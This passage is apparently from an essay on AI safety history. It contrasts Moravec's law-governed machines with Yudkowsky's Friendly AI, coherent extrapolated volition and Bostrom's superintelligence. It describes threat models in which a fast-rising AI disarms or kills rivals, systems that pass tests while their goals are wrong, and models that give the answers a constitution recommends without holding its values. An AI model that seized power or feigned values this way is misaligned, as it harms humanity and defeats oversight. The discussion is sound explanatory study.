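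For this reason Yudkowsky hoped the AI could prove that each revision preserved its goals. In 2004 he called this "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and thought choosing a safe goal was the hard part. That was too optimistic. In 2013 he and a colleague described an obstacle, based on Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, that makes it hard for a machine to justify trusting a successor that relies on the same kind of proof.

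Moravec imagined that his Exes would have constitutions as durable as a Friendly AI's goals, but that they would deliberately leave them unquestioned. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to question its principles and keep them because they survived the questioning. Less friendly machines could still undermine this if they grew faster, so a Friendly AI is best able to keep its goals if it has no serious rivals.

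### One machine or many

Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rivals. He suggested that getting to human-level AI would be much harder than going from there to superintelligence, so the last step might take days rather than years. The new machine could then design better hardware, improve its own program and invent weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. It could block other agents, kill them or persuade them to change what they were doing.

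Yudkowsky argued more fully for a sudden rise in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on catastrophes. When he circulated it before publication, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the 2001 work. He thought people misjudged the speed of the rise because they pictured intelligence as a range from a dull person to Einstein. In his 2006 draft, he put that whole range inside "a small dot" on the scale from an amoeba to a human.

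He compared self-improvement to the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. If each fission causes fewer than one other on average, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile the number reached 1.0006, and the reaction then doubled every two minutes. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI allows it to find 0.9 further improvements, it will make ten in all and stop. If the number is 1.1, the fiftieth round will be more than a hundred times as large as the first. A small difference in ability could therefore separate a machine that needs human engineers from one that quickly surpasses them.

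The table compares this picture with Moravec's.

| | Moravec's plan | Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the power | Many competing companies | Probably one AI, far ahead of any other |
| What guides the machines | Laws that voters write and revise | Goals that the AI itself upholds and corrects |
| How fast they surpass people | Over decades, with time for tuning | Possibly within days |
| Where people are protected | On Earth, for a while | Wherever the AI can reach |
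| What happens after a failure | Lawful companies police the outlaw | There may be no second chance |
| What happens in the long run | Machines replace people and remember them | Human values continue, perhaps in changed people |

Most of these differences follow from how fast machines are expected to improve. If they improve over decades, each company has rivals of similar strength that can stop it if it breaks the law, and lawmakers can see what goes wrong. If one machine can pass all the others within days, a legislature won't have time to meet, and the companies that are supposed to police the machine will be almost as helpless as people. Moravec's plan would then fail at the first serious mistake. But if progress is slow, designing a single AI to be trusted with everything is an enormous and unnecessary risk.

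Progress up to 2026 looked more like Moravec's version, because several companies had models of similar ability and improved them over years. This is weaker evidence against a sudden rise than it seems, since the reaction in Fermi's pile also stayed small until the pile passed the threshold. It shows that machines can become very useful and get a lot of public attention before any sudden rise begins.

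Moravec's plan protected Earth by sending dangerous beings away, but the wave that ended humanity's retirement came from where they had gone. In 2001 Yudkowsky mentioned a superintelligence that might act as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. If it were Friendly, it could stop such a wave from starting and protect a late emigrant from neighbours that might try to consume them. But it would have to restrict the "absolute freedom" that Moravec promised to people who left, and those who distrusted the AI would have nowhere to go.

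Under both plans, there would be plenty for everyone. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence could end disease, poverty and ageing, and let people choose to become software. He thought that how the wealth was divided might matter less than making sure everybody got some, since even a tiny share would pay for a very long and very good life. Moravec felt much the same about the pension, but he still needed taxes to move the wealth from companies to people, whereas Bostrom's AI would hand it out because it wanted to.

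### What humanity would want if it knew more

A machine with this much power would need a very well-chosen goal. Moravec would have let voters decide what his companies should do. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should instead work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The answer should also reflect how people would develop together, rather than what each would decide alone. He called what humanity would want under these conditions its coherent extrapolated volition.

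He explained the idea with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would do what he asked but wouldn't help him. The AI has to correct only that one belief to work out that he really wants box B.

In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says Steve has to be stopped from hurting people, but in fact he hates Steve. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his decision. Yudkowsky therefore would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

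The AI would make such predictions for everybody and look for agreement. It would give less weight to a wish that it could not predict reliably, that contradicted itself, or that the person today would find hard to understand. A strong and clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky gave the example of an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Within two days of writing these rules, he suspected that most of them should be left out of the AI's first program, because they might make it too hard to replace.

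Yudkowsky wanted his proposal to be only a starting point. If the extrapolated wishes of humanity favoured a different kind of AI, a constitution or no AI at all, the system would replace itself or shut down. This was his answer to programmers who hoped to write perfect principles at the first attempt. Before the final launch, a person he called the Last Judge might approve or reject the predicted outcome. The programmers could switch the AI off until then, but they were not to steer it, because that would amount to taking over the world.

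Extrapolated volition has one important advantage over the voting in Moravec's plan. Companies could talk his voters into a pension formula that few of them understood. An AI acting on extrapolated volition would follow what the pensioners would have chosen if they had understood the formula, so companies would gain nothing by fooling them.

The corresponding disadvantage is that voters can repeal a law they hate, but people who hate what the AI does might be told that they would like it if they were wiser, and they would have no way to check. Yudkowsky wrote that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering for somebody's own good. But he thought an AI needed different rules, since a genie that obeyed a foolish wish could kill the person who made it. He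 expected direct votes to matter more as people became wiser.

The proposal also does not guarantee a future that humanity could now accept. Yudkowsky listed shocking possibilities, including that everyone might become software "whether they like it or not", which is close to Moravec's ending. He thought even a good future would contain something that horrified us, just as Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of the year 2000. Unlike Moravec's wave, though, the change would have to follow from what people would want rather than from who was strongest.

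Yudkowsky also worried that the majority might be selfish. If 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity didn't care about fairness, that majority might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He refused to write a bill of rights into the AI to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong and thought imposing them would be another way of taking over the world. His remaining protection was the Last Judge. Moravec would have installed human rights provisions from the start, which seems wiser for at least a few rights, such as protection from torture, even if later generations had to live with some mistakes.

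Yudkowsky was more careful than Moravec about simulated people. To predict what humanity would want, an AI might have to model minds in such detail that the models became people. He wanted to forbid this, even though the ban could make the predictions less accurate or even prevent the AI from starting them. Moravec set no such limit on his superminds' replays of history.

Moravec and Yudkowsky both imagined intelligence spreading across the stars. Yudkowsky hoped it would carry love, fairness, fun and even "juvenile mischief" with it, and thought the people alive now had to pass these on. Moravec also spoke of heirs, but he left what they would inherit to competition.

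### Can anyone choose and check such a goal?

The most obvious objection to Friendly AI is that nobody knows how to specify its goal. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Bostrom described an AI built to make paperclips that turns first Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Both failures come from goals that leave out almost everything people care about. Extrapolated volition is supposed to include all of it, but programmers would still have to define the extrapolation in code, and the 2004 essay did not say how.

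Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence for help. It could estimate how we would judge the possible outcomes if we had more time, memory and intelligence, and work out what we meant by a request. This reduces the danger of bad wording. But the AI will give a useful answer only if its goals already include helping us, so the programmers would have to get at least that goal right without its help. Yudkowsky replied that they need only make a satisfactory beginning, which the AI could improve. It is unclear how good that beginning would have to be, since a small early mistake might affect everything the AI later counts as an improvement.

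Checking the goal is a separate problem. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that engineers can promise that a bridge will hold 30 tonnes because they choose a design they understand and add a safety margin, without having to predict what every possible bridge would do. He feared that AI researchers would combine methods that seemed to work and hope for the best, as alchemists did when they tried to turn lead into gold. He argued that the danger was in wrongly believing one had built a friendly AI, since not knowing how to build one was not a disaster by itself.

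In the published chapter he told a story, possibly a legend, about a program that learned to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passed its tests but failed in use. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. An AI that makes people smile by being helpful might likewise pass every test while it is weak and fail only when it becomes strong enough to produce smiles in some other way, and by then there may be nobody left to correct it.

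Moravec's companies could fail in the same way, since their laws might work only in the conditions under which people tuned them. But he expected failures and planned for them. The second main objection to Friendly AI is that everything depends on one design. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the design is badly wrong, the chance of losing everything is just as high.

Supporters could answer that Moravec's many companies would not be much safer, because they would share the same law, and that nobody will have a choice if the first superintelligence overpowers the rest. Both replies are fair, but neither makes the single design safer, and they are better arguments for waiting. Bostrom considered delay in 2003 and decided against it. He expected someone to build superintelligence eventually and thought it could protect humanity from other dangers such as nanotechnology, so he favored building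 it as soon as possible, but "with great care".

A single design also gives its builders extraordinary power. Bostrom warned that they might make the machine serve only themselves. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give if the builders were al-Qaeda terrorists who honestly wanted to avoid a mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, so he would tell them to include all of humanity and to allow for their own errors. He thought he should take the same advice. This argument is persuasive to builders who doubt their own wisdom, but it has no effect on those who only want to rule.

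Muehlhauser and Helm, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, later wrote that giving an AI our goals before it outgrew our control might be the only lasting solution. That may be true even if nobody can give an AI our goals. Burden (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, calls most thinking on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative. The Friendly AI proposals described possible failures much more precisely than Moravec had, but no experiments supported them either.

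### What happened to the proposals

Yudkowsky eventually concluded that nobody would solve these problems in time. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well enough, and its makers can't read its goals from those numbers. They expected a superintelligence built by anything like these methods to kill everyone, and called for an international ban. They suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

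In 2001 he had marked both regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign in his list of policies. By 2025 he wanted a much stricter version of what Joy had proposed. He had not decided that friendly machines were impossible. His standard for building one had stayed about the same, but the companies now close to building powerful AI were not using methods that could meet it.

Those companies do train their models on written principles, which resemble Moravec's built-in law. In a method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a list of principles, and a model then judges which of two answers fits them better. Those judgements guide further training. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which sets out whose instructions its models should put first, and has trained some of them to reason about its rules before they answer. The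 constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is closer to Yudkowsky's approach, because in it Anthropic explains the reasons for its principles and hopes the model will accept them as its own. Anthropic also asks the model not to undermine human oversight, in case training has given it bad values without anyone noticing. The companies revise these documents, whereas voters would revise Moravec's laws. The documents also lack the guarantee that Yudkowsky wanted, since a model can learn to give the answers a constitution recommends without having the values it describes.
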